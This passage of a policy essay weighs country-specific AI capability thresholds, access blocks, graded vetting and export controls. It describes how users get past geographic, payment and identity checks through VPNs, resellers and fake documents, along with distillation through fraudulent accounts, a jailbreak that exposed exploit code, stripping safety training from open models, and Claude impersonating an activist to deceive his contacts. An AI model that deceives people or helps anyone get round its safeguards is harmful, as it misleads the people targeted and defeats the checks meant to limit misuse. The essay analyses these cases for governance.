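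The operators in Bangladesh, Kenya and the Central African Republic seem to have been in the countries they targeted, so a local restriction could have inconvenienced them, though it might not have stopped them. Anthropic already blocks access from Iran, but operators at three Iranian state institutions used foreign phone numbers and software that hides a user's location.

Operators can also use a model to hold conversations on their behalf. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and chat with his contacts, who probably did not know they were talking to an AI system. Foreign operators can thus use the persuasive power of conversation on people who have no access to the model themselves. A more persuasive model could make a large difference here, unlike with the fake news sites.

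A developer should not use a low persuasion score with British participants as evidence that a model is safe everywhere. It could keep one threshold but test the model on several audiences, in their own languages, and count the threshold as crossed if the model crosses it with any of them. The stronger safeguards would then have to apply to users in every country, because an operator anywhere could aim the model at the most persuadable audience.

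Local rules make more sense when ordinary users talk to a chatbot directly. A developer could prevent its chatbot from recommending candidates to people in a country about to vote, and most of the people affected would be voters there. But this assumes that the developer isn't trying to persuade them itself. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. A stricter threshold in South Africa would not have kept users elsewhere from seeing those claims.

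Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits to detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers. An auditor could ask the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. To protect voters in Bangladesh, the auditor would need to ask the questions in Bengali.

### When a government declares its public vulnerable

A persuasion threshold based on local vulnerability would need someone to decide how vulnerable each country is. If governments made that decision, a government facing a difficult election could declare its citizens easy to manipulate and demand that chatbots refuse to discuss politics. Nobody could easily disprove the claim, because nobody has measured persuasion in most countries. A government can also exaggerate its vulnerability to hacking, but it gains less because limits on AI help with hacking do not silence its critics.

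Many of the operations that Anthropic uncovered helped the people in power. The radio operation in the Central African Republic supported the government, and staff contracts that Claude drafted required loyalty to the president. The Kenyan posts favoured the ruling coalition, although Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. In Iran, state institutions ran the campaigns themselves.

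In the Malaysian case, the Turkish company presented its platform as a defence against disinformation while using it to run fake accounts and invent allegations against an opposition politician. Someone asked the system for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. If a regulator hired such a company to assess threats to voters, the company could report its client's critics as manipulators.

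Restrictions on political uses of AI would also affect governments and opposition parties unequally. A government with a national broadcaster can reach voters without a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. An opposition party that could not afford speechwriters might lose more from a ban than the government would.

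These dangers are a strong reason not to let governments set persuasion thresholds for their own citizens, but developers can still protect elections. They could base extra safeguards on the language and subject of the content instead of the user's location. In the weeks before a vote in Bangladesh, for example, a developer could look more closely at accounts that produce large amounts of Bengali text about Bangladeshi parties, whether the user is in Dhaka or London. The safeguard would start on a date known in advance, and no government would have to declare an emergency.

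Language alone would be too broad a criterion, since French would cover the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo and France. The developer would also need to look for the names of candidates, parties and places, and to have reviewers who understood local politics. It should also check that its safeguards worked in the language, because refusals are often weaker in languages with little training text.

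The safeguards should target deception rather than particular opinions. The Kenyan operator asked for posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated 29 accounts to avoid detection. A developer can act on such behaviour whichever party benefits. A real campaign might also ask for 50 posts, so reviewers would have to check whether it planned to publish them under its own name. Campaigners would also need a quick way to appeal before the vote.

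Developers could also publish how many accounts they restricted before each election, which parties the content supported, and any government requests. If nearly all the restricted accounts supported the opposition, journalists and election observers could ask why. A government could still require broader censorship by law, and a company that wanted to keep operating there might comply. Publishing the government's requests would at least let people outside the country see what it had asked for.

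## Whether access to a model can be limited by country

A threshold that differs by country works only if the developer can keep a model out of the countries where it counts as too dangerous. Anthropic already tries to keep Claude out of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though for legal and security reasons rather than because those countries have weak defences. The block on China is the best evidence of how well such restrictions work.

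### Checks on location, payment and identity

The simplest block uses a visitor's internet address, which shows roughly where a device is. It stops people who make no effort to get around it, but a virtual private network (VPN) defeats it by routing traffic through a computer in another country. Anthropic therefore also asks for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. In April 2026 the company began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

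Each check has led people to sell ways around it. Sellers supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards, AI tools produce convincing fake documents, and middlemen pay people in poorer countries to complete the identity checks. Criminals can later reuse those people's faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, so country limits meant to protect people in poorly defended countries could expose some of them to identity theft.

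Many Chinese users avoid the checks by paying a "transfer station", a reseller that holds foreign accounts and forwards requests through a server abroad. Qian found prices 70 to 90 percent below Anthropic's own. Resellers share flat-rate subscriptions among many customers, exploit discounts, sometimes substitute a cheaper model, and may sell records of what their customers typed. These low prices remove the usual deterrent of a block, which is that it makes access expensive.

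*WIRED*'s *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often lose their Claude accounts to enforcement without warning, even when they use VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Chinese social media quickly filled with posts from people who had tried it.

Resale also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic sees the reseller's address and account instead of the user's, and if it bans the account, the reseller can switch to another. A would-be attacker in a blocked country may therefore be harder to trace than one in a country that Anthropic serves.

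### How much gets through

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the largest figures for use from a blocked country. Three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were collecting answers for distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A country-specific limit on a new model might therefore fail within a day against a well-organised user.

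Academic papers provide a more systematic sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined code published with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 (23%) used an unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access.

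The 92 projects included authors in countries with full access, so the share in blocked countries was probably higher than 23%. But this figure is for researchers, and nobody appears to have measured what share of would-be attackers in a blocked country gets access anyway. That share determines whether a ban works in the example of countries A and B.

Customers of resellers don't always get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 models offered by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The block still partly works against an attacker who pays a reseller for a strong model and gets a weak one.

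More recent results suggest that many resellers do provide the model they advertise. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They detected differences from the official model's answers at seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the other ten, but none at the remaining 11. They sent every request from the United States, so they did not show that people in blocked countries used these services. Still, OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for hacking, and third parties were reselling access to it within about two months of its release. Their customers presumably got the public version, with its safeguards.

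### Vetting business customers

Companies have registered owners, so a developer can check them more thoroughly than individuals. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this by barring any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore lost access, even though Singapore is a supported region.

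Chinese companies found other ways to access Claude. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises a press report, Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through a network connected to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions, which they used through VPNs. Checking who owns a company cannot catch employees who sign up as private customers.

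### The licence order of June 2026

Governments can also require a licence before a company provides a model to foreigners. The United States did this for the first time in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before either model could reach any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

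Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. It explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

The government's reasons are only partly known. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, also mentions a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June.

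Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. When it repeated the Amazon test, every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, weaker models could still give foreign users everything the order denied them.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, these grounds had never before been used for a requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls did not cover remote use of software, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to such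 use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the exemption covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

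The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations.

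The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of how well defended the country receiving the model was. It treated an engineer at Estonia's cyber agency the same as a user in a country with no response team. A Canadian programmer in Boston needed a licence, although any local attack would have faced American defences. A government that wanted to protect poorly defended countries would have listed those countries and left out Britain. The case is therefore not an example of a context-dependent threshold.

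The episode shows that a developer cannot apply a nationality rule within hours to a service that has not asked its users for passports. Nationality is harder to check than location, because neither an internet address nor a billing address reveals citizenship. Anthropic could probably have blocked a list of countries that same evening with the tools it already uses for China, though some users would have got around the block, as they do there. With months of warning, it might also have collected identity documents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

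Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, the case doesn't show how many foreigners would have evaded a working licence system. It does suggest that approving organisations is practical, since the government and Anthropic cleared more than a hundred in two weeks. An approved organisation can take responsibility for its staff, so Anthropic didn't have to check each employee's passport.

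The order also drew some interest to models that no government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by more than 30% the following Monday, after the company released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and contrasted it with models that can suddenly become unavailable.

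### Models that anyone can download

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer limit access by country, monitor users, close accounts or update safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. An attacker might not need to remove safeguards from GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

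A model's size partly limits who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, which could check its customers. But companies in many countries can host the same files, so a customer turned away by one can try another, much as buyers of synthetic DNA can try another supplier.

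A country-specific limit on a closed model matters only until a downloadable model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index.

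Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* then put it at six to seven months in October. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not mean the gap has started to widen again.

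The table applies each estimate to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag | When a downloadable model would match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | About 3 months | Early December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |

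The first date has just passed, and no downloadable model is known to match Astra at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests, which implies a lag of about five months, from June to November. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5 from one country at release, the limit would have lost most of its purpose by November.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has settled the question of whether to limit access. This is largely right about thresholds, because once a downloadable model passes the capability threshold set for a country, withholding equally capable closed models does little to stop attackers there.

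A delay can still be useful. In six and a half months, an organisation that installs patches every 90 days would install them twice. If a fifth of would-be attackers got access through resellers from the start, the delay would prevent about as much use as a fully effective ban of 5.2 months. But the developer would have to impose a new delay with each new model, and this would keep the country's defenders permanently behind unless they had separate access.

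Leaks may also shorten the lag. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is one of three companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. Anthropic argues that distillation lets companies acquire abilities in a fraction of the time needed to develop them. If Anthropic is right, people who got past the block on China helped create models that anyone can download. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and it has not shown how much of their progress came from Claude.

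### China's draft export controls

The lag depends heavily on China, whose companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

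The American order from the Commerce Department treated remote use of Fable 5 as an export, whereas the Chinese draft does not restrict remote use. Under the draft, a company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Nairobi data centre, but could let people in Nairobi use the same model on servers in China without one. Such a rule would give China more control over where its technology goes, but would do little to keep a dangerous ability from users in Kenya.

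The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But if a new open-weight release needs a licence, even a simplified one, the government could delay it and so lengthen the lag. Woodward and Rogoyski report analysts' view that China might restrict its models if, for example, someone used them to attack Chinese interests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and that this requirement lasts until a final list takes effect.

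### Checking the user instead of the country

Developers can instead base access on who the user is and what they want to do. *MAIAM* proposes three tiers. Anyone could use models of limited ability for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could register to use stronger models, subject to identity checks and usage rules that become stricter as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, under agreements that let the developer record their use and withdraw access.

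A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model would go into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not move a strong hacking model into the open tier by marketing it for education.

Under this system, a criminal would face the same questions in every country, and a hospital's security team could keep a tool that a national ban would take away. Vetting is also easier with a small group. A company can speak to a hundred organisations, sign contracts with them and check who runs them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model for hundreds of millions of people, which is too many to investigate individually.

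Graded access can also fail, because an employee of an approved organisation could misuse a model, share a password or resell access. There seems to be no published measurement of how often this happens, so it is unclear how much better these programmes prevent unauthorised access and misuse than national blocks do. Contracts and usage limits would help, as would the developer's ability to cut off an organisation it can identify.

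Purpose is harder to verify than identity. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the attackers got Claude's help by claiming that they were doing defensive security testing. A developer therefore has to compare what users do with what they said they would do. If a team has approval to test a hospital's network and starts scanning a foreign bank, the developer should stop the team and ask why. To do this, the developer must keep records of use, which some customers will not want. Anthropic already retains Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it has lost goodwill as a result.

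Somebody also has to vouch for organisations the developer doesn't know. *MAIAM* would give much of this work to national AI safety institutes, which most countries lack. A national response team could confirm that a hospital or power company is genuine, and a regional body could do so where no team exists. Groups that a government dislikes should have another way to be verified, such as an independent newspaper that wants to test its own website for flaws.

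Graded access can become a national limit again if one government decides who is on the list. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington about its international partners when the controls ended. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, applying them to applicants from every country it may legally serve, and reporting how many applicants it accepts and rejects from each country.

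## One standard, national standards, or a common minimum

A developer with a newly capable model could apply one threshold and one set of safeguards everywhere, follow a separate threshold for each country, or keep one threshold but vary the safeguards or access by country. It could also base the threshold on the least protected country affected, and give that country time and help to improve its protections. Because models and their effects can cross borders, none of these designs would work exactly as written.

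### Four ways to treat the same model

The worked example of countries A and B shows how the designs differ. If a quarter of attacks cross the border, A's threshold is 5 and B's is 2.5. Suppose a developer finishes a model of capability 4, which is acceptable in A but not in B. Suppose also that either extra safeguards or a ban in B would stop four out of five attackers. If B's security teams get full use of the model, they eventually cut the success rate of attacks on B from 0.5 to 0.3.

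| Design | What the developer does | Yearly loss in A | Yearly loss in B at first | Yearly loss in B after its defenders catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform threshold of 5 | Opens the model to everyone | 40 | 200 | 120 |
| National thresholds of 5 and 2.5 | Opens the model in A and withholds it from B | 32 | 80 | 80, because B's defenders never get the model |
| Threshold of 2.5, with safeguards that vary | Opens the model in A, adds safeguards in B, and gives B's vetted defenders full use | 32 | 80 | 48 |
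| Threshold of 2.5, with time and help for B | Adds safeguards in both countries and gives B's vetted defenders full use | 8 | 40 | 24 |

In the last design, the developer lifts the extra safeguards once B has caught up. By then B's threshold has risen to 4, so the model is acceptable there. A then loses 40 a year and B loses 120, the same as under the uniform threshold of 5. While B's defenders are catching up, however, B loses 200 a year under the uniform threshold and 40 under the last design.

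A uniform threshold could also be set at 2.5. B would then lose 40 a year from the start, but its security teams would face the same filters as everyone else and could not make full use of the model to improve their defences.

### The case for one rule

The usual argument for a uniform threshold is that separate ones would start a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of such a race in September, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), and Anthropic gives the same reason for wanting countries to harmonise their rules. If a country with a loose threshold gets new models months before its neighbours, the neighbours have a reason to loosen theirs. Resellers can then supply the model from the country with the loosest threshold to the rest. There is little direct evidence of such a race so far, since few governments have set capability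 thresholds.

A single rule also takes less work to apply. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, so separate versions for 190 countries would require 760 judgements about each new model. Small countries would have to check many of these judgements themselves or take the developer's word for them.

Countries can get much of this saving by sharing evidence, even if their thresholds differ. Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to a UN transcript. Countries would agree on terms, risk categories, incident reports and ways to test models in several languages, and work towards recognising one another's tests and audits. A laboratory in San José could then rely on a test from Singapore, while Costa Rica would still decide for itself what result was good enough.

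Experts tend to favour internationally harmonised thresholds. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether thresholds should be harmonised, the average answer was 1.14 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). But about three-fifths of respondents lived in the United States, Britain or France. In the survey's report, "deployment context" refers to how developers release a model, such as through an online interface or as a download, not to the country where it is deployed.

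The main objection to a uniform threshold is that rich countries would probably write it with their own defences in mind, as OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" suggests. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them.

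A rule that needs everyone's agreement may also be weak. When the Paris Call on AI safety launched, it set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China had signed. By the summit two weeks later, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would give companies a reason to sign, but the principles would still need specific limits to work as a threshold.

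### Local rules and the Basel precedent

The argument for varying thresholds by country is that the same capability can do more harm in some countries than in others. The same poison might kill eight times as many people in a city without antidotes, and the same conversation with a chatbot moved voters more than twice as far in Poland as in the United States. A uniform threshold either ignores these differences or imposes limits on every country that only the more vulnerable ones need.

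Few people seem to defend a full set of national thresholds, but some leaders want more local control. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that Guterres said no single model for managing AI risk suits every country. But he also wants comparable tests, common terms and more capacity for countries to check that AI systems work safely in local conditions. These measures would produce shared evidence for local decisions without requiring a different capability threshold in each country.

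National thresholds would depend on measures of readiness that are too noisy to set thresholds by and that governments could manipulate. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A more serious problem is that the countries with the weakest defences would lose the tools that could strengthen them. In the table, national thresholds leave B's loss at 80 because its security teams never get the model. A developer that varies safeguards can avoid this by giving vetted defenders full use. However, stricter safeguards in B do not affect attackers in A, who cause 50 of the 80, so B also needs safeguards in A to be stricter.

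Bank regulation offers a way for one country's rule to bind companies elsewhere. Basel III is a set of minimum standards that regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers do not repay. On top of this common minimum, each country can require an extra buffer, normally at most 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, when lending there grows dangerously fast.

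Other countries then apply that buffer to their own banks' lending there. If Norway requires 2.5%, German regulators make German banks hold 2.5% against loans to Norwegian companies and households, even if Germany's own buffer is lower. A bank with 60% of such lending in a country with a 1% buffer and 40% in one with a 2.5% buffer needs an overall buffer of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 1.6%. German regulators may demand more for lending in Norway but not less, so foreign banks cannot undercut Norwegian ones by following a looser rule from home.

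Under the AI equivalent, American regulators would make American developers follow a Malaysian rule whenever someone uses a model to target Malaysia, wherever the user is. This could work for election propaganda, because the text names the parties and politicians. It would work less well for hacking, because a developer often cannot tell whose network a piece of code will attack, whereas a bank knows where its borrowers are.

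The comparison also fails because a model's ability can't be divided the way capital can. A bank can hold a little more capital for each risky loan, but an attacker who gets a model's help gets all of it. Bank regulators also have a common, if imperfect, guide for setting the buffer, which compares the amount of credit in an economy with its long-term trend. No similar measure exists for a country's defences against hackers. Still, the precedent shows that a common minimum can coexist with local additions, as long as other countries enforce the additions.

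### Who may accept a risk for a country

Some people would object to any design in which foreign companies or governments decide how much risk a country may take. A country's own government answers to the people who would suffer the harm and enjoy the benefits, at least where elections are fair. It may also know that a model's benefit to the country's hospitals outweighs the risk of hacking at its banks. In their view, an American company that withheld the model for the country's own good would be making a choice that belongs to the country's citizens.

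RotaShield shows what can go wrong when a rich country's decision takes effect everywhere. In 1998 American regulators licensed it as the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By July 1999 health officials had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants and suspended its use. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at around one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

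Stopping the vaccine was reasonable in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year. With about four million births a year, routine vaccination there could have caused about 400 obstructions annually, though doctors can treat most of them. But worldwide, the virus killed more than 400,000 children a year. If it killed one child in 300 in a poor country and the vaccine prevented half of those deaths, vaccinating a million infants would have saved about 1,700 lives and caused about 100 obstructions. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented about 17 deaths for each one it caused.

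Other governments could have used RotaShield, but they would have had to explain why they were giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected. Replacements became widely available only about seven years after the withdrawal. The case suggests that a safety decision should count the harm of going without a product, and that this harm is often greatest in poor countries.

AI differs from the vaccine because the people who benefit from a model are often not the people it harms. A vaccinated child bears the risk and gets the protection, and nobody can use the vaccine to attack a child in another country. The precedent is therefore of little help in deciding whether to open a model to everyone, but it applies much better to giving defenders access. Withholding a hacking model from a ministry's security team is like withholding a vaccine where the disease is common, except that attackers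 may get the model anyway.

The usual reply to the sovereignty argument is that a country's choices can also harm other countries. This reply is stronger when more of the harm falls abroad. If the developer opens the model of capability 4 to everyone in B, users there cause losses of 150 in B and 10 in A, so B's government can fairly argue that the decision is mostly its own. If the developer opens it to everyone in A, users there cause losses of 30 in A and 50 in B, so A has the weaker claim to decide alone, even though it is the well-defended country. No government can accept the risk of a pandemic on behalf of its neighbours.

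Countries harmed by models deployed elsewhere can reasonably ask for more than a warning. According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. Compensation would make developers consider harm in countries where they have few customers, but someone would have to prove which model the attacker used.

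A kill switch would help if an AI agent malfunctioned inside a Barbadian ministry, but it would not stop an attacker in another country. If the switch covered every user, Barbados's own security teams would lose access to the model during the attack, so the government would need to be able to exempt them.

### Time to catch up

The strongest argument for a common minimum is that a period of restricted access gives defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, develops this idea in her post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which opposes trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. She explains that the first model to reach a given ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a good gaming chip can often run something that once needed a world-class computing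 cluster.

A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more people and machines each year, becoming more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require enriched uranium, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that stopping their spread has still taken a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

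Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and the point when it becomes widespread. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the people who run power grids, build the new model's abilities into security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, they can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection. She offers these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

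Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, or researchers can lengthen it by predicting the ability sooner, for example through uplift trials. A warning three months before a model's first release adds as much preparation time as a three-month delay in wide release afterwards, and nobody has to go without the model.

Bernardi and colleagues treat this kind of preparation as a second branch of AI policy, much as climate policy includes adapting to climate change as well as cutting emissions. They divide the measures into those that prevent harmful use, those that stop an attempt from succeeding, and those that limit the damage afterwards. Society has to identify a risk, choose and carry out a response, and check whether it worked. "Resilience", their term for the capacity to keep doing this, depends on institutions with enough money and technical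 skill, so the countries that most need time to prepare are the least able to use it without help.

They also give a reason to doubt that a short buffer is enough, since governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. In hacking, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, several new threats may arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

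Somebody has to decide when the wait ends. If it ends when the developer's own country is ready, the least protected countries benefit little from it. If it ends when every country is ready, it may never end, because some governments are at war or barely function. A government could also claim to be unready in order to delay a foreign company's product.

Suppose the best-defended countries need one month to prepare, most need six, and the slowest needs three years. If a comparable downloadable model appears after six months, keeping the extra safeguards any longer does little to stop attackers but still blocks some honest users' requests. In the example of A and B, the safeguards prevent losses of 160 a year in B and 32 in A while B's defenders are still catching up. Waiting for them is worthwhile only if the losses the safeguards cause honest users in both countries total less than 16 a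 month.

The needs of the least protected countries should therefore determine what has to happen during the wait, but their overall readiness should not determine how long it lasts. For each release, a developer could commit to offering the model to every national response team or a regional substitute, using it to check the software that essential services in those countries depend on, and helping the operators install the repairs. The extra safeguards could end once this help has arrived, or at the latest when people can download an equally dangerous model. Governments would gain nothing by looking unprepared, because the test would be whether the developer had delivered the help.

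This deadline suits hacking better than biology. Even after a downloadable model could help someone start a pandemic, a developer might keep its own safeguards, because slightly reducing the number of people who try could matter a great deal. Countries with slow disease detection would also need help for much longer than six months.

### Who could decide

Developers make most of these decisions now. They know their models best and can act within a day, but they also profit from an early release. Experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed more strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds than with any other (average −1.43). Anthropic itself argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Self-regulation still has powerful support. The Brussels Times' *UN chief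 calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together top executives in September, and that they signed an agreement relying mainly on self-regulation.

The governments of countries where a model is deployed have a better claim to speak for the people at risk, and they know more about local defences. But a government that counts only losses at home will be too lenient about attacks on other countries. Many governments also cannot test models. The Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian warns that access to fast-moving technology will mean little without the capacity to use it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). A right to set a national threshold would likewise mean little to a country that had to rely on the developer's own test results. The surveyed experts mildly opposed leaving thresholds to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels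 that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08).

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has the most relevant technical experience, since its members have already tested models together in ten languages. It could run the shared tests and report how a model performs against both weakly and strongly defended systems. But most countries have no such institute, and the network cannot order a company to delay a release. If it also decided how much risk was acceptable, a few countries, most of them rich, would be deciding for everyone else.

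Guterres thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it includes nearly every country. At Bridgetown he called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country carry these out. This is close to a common minimum with help for the least protected countries, although he did not propose a capability threshold or say which country's defences one should be based on.

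The help depends on money that nobody has yet guaranteed. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, and summit participants suggested regional pools of computing power. The summit's final document urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them to invest.

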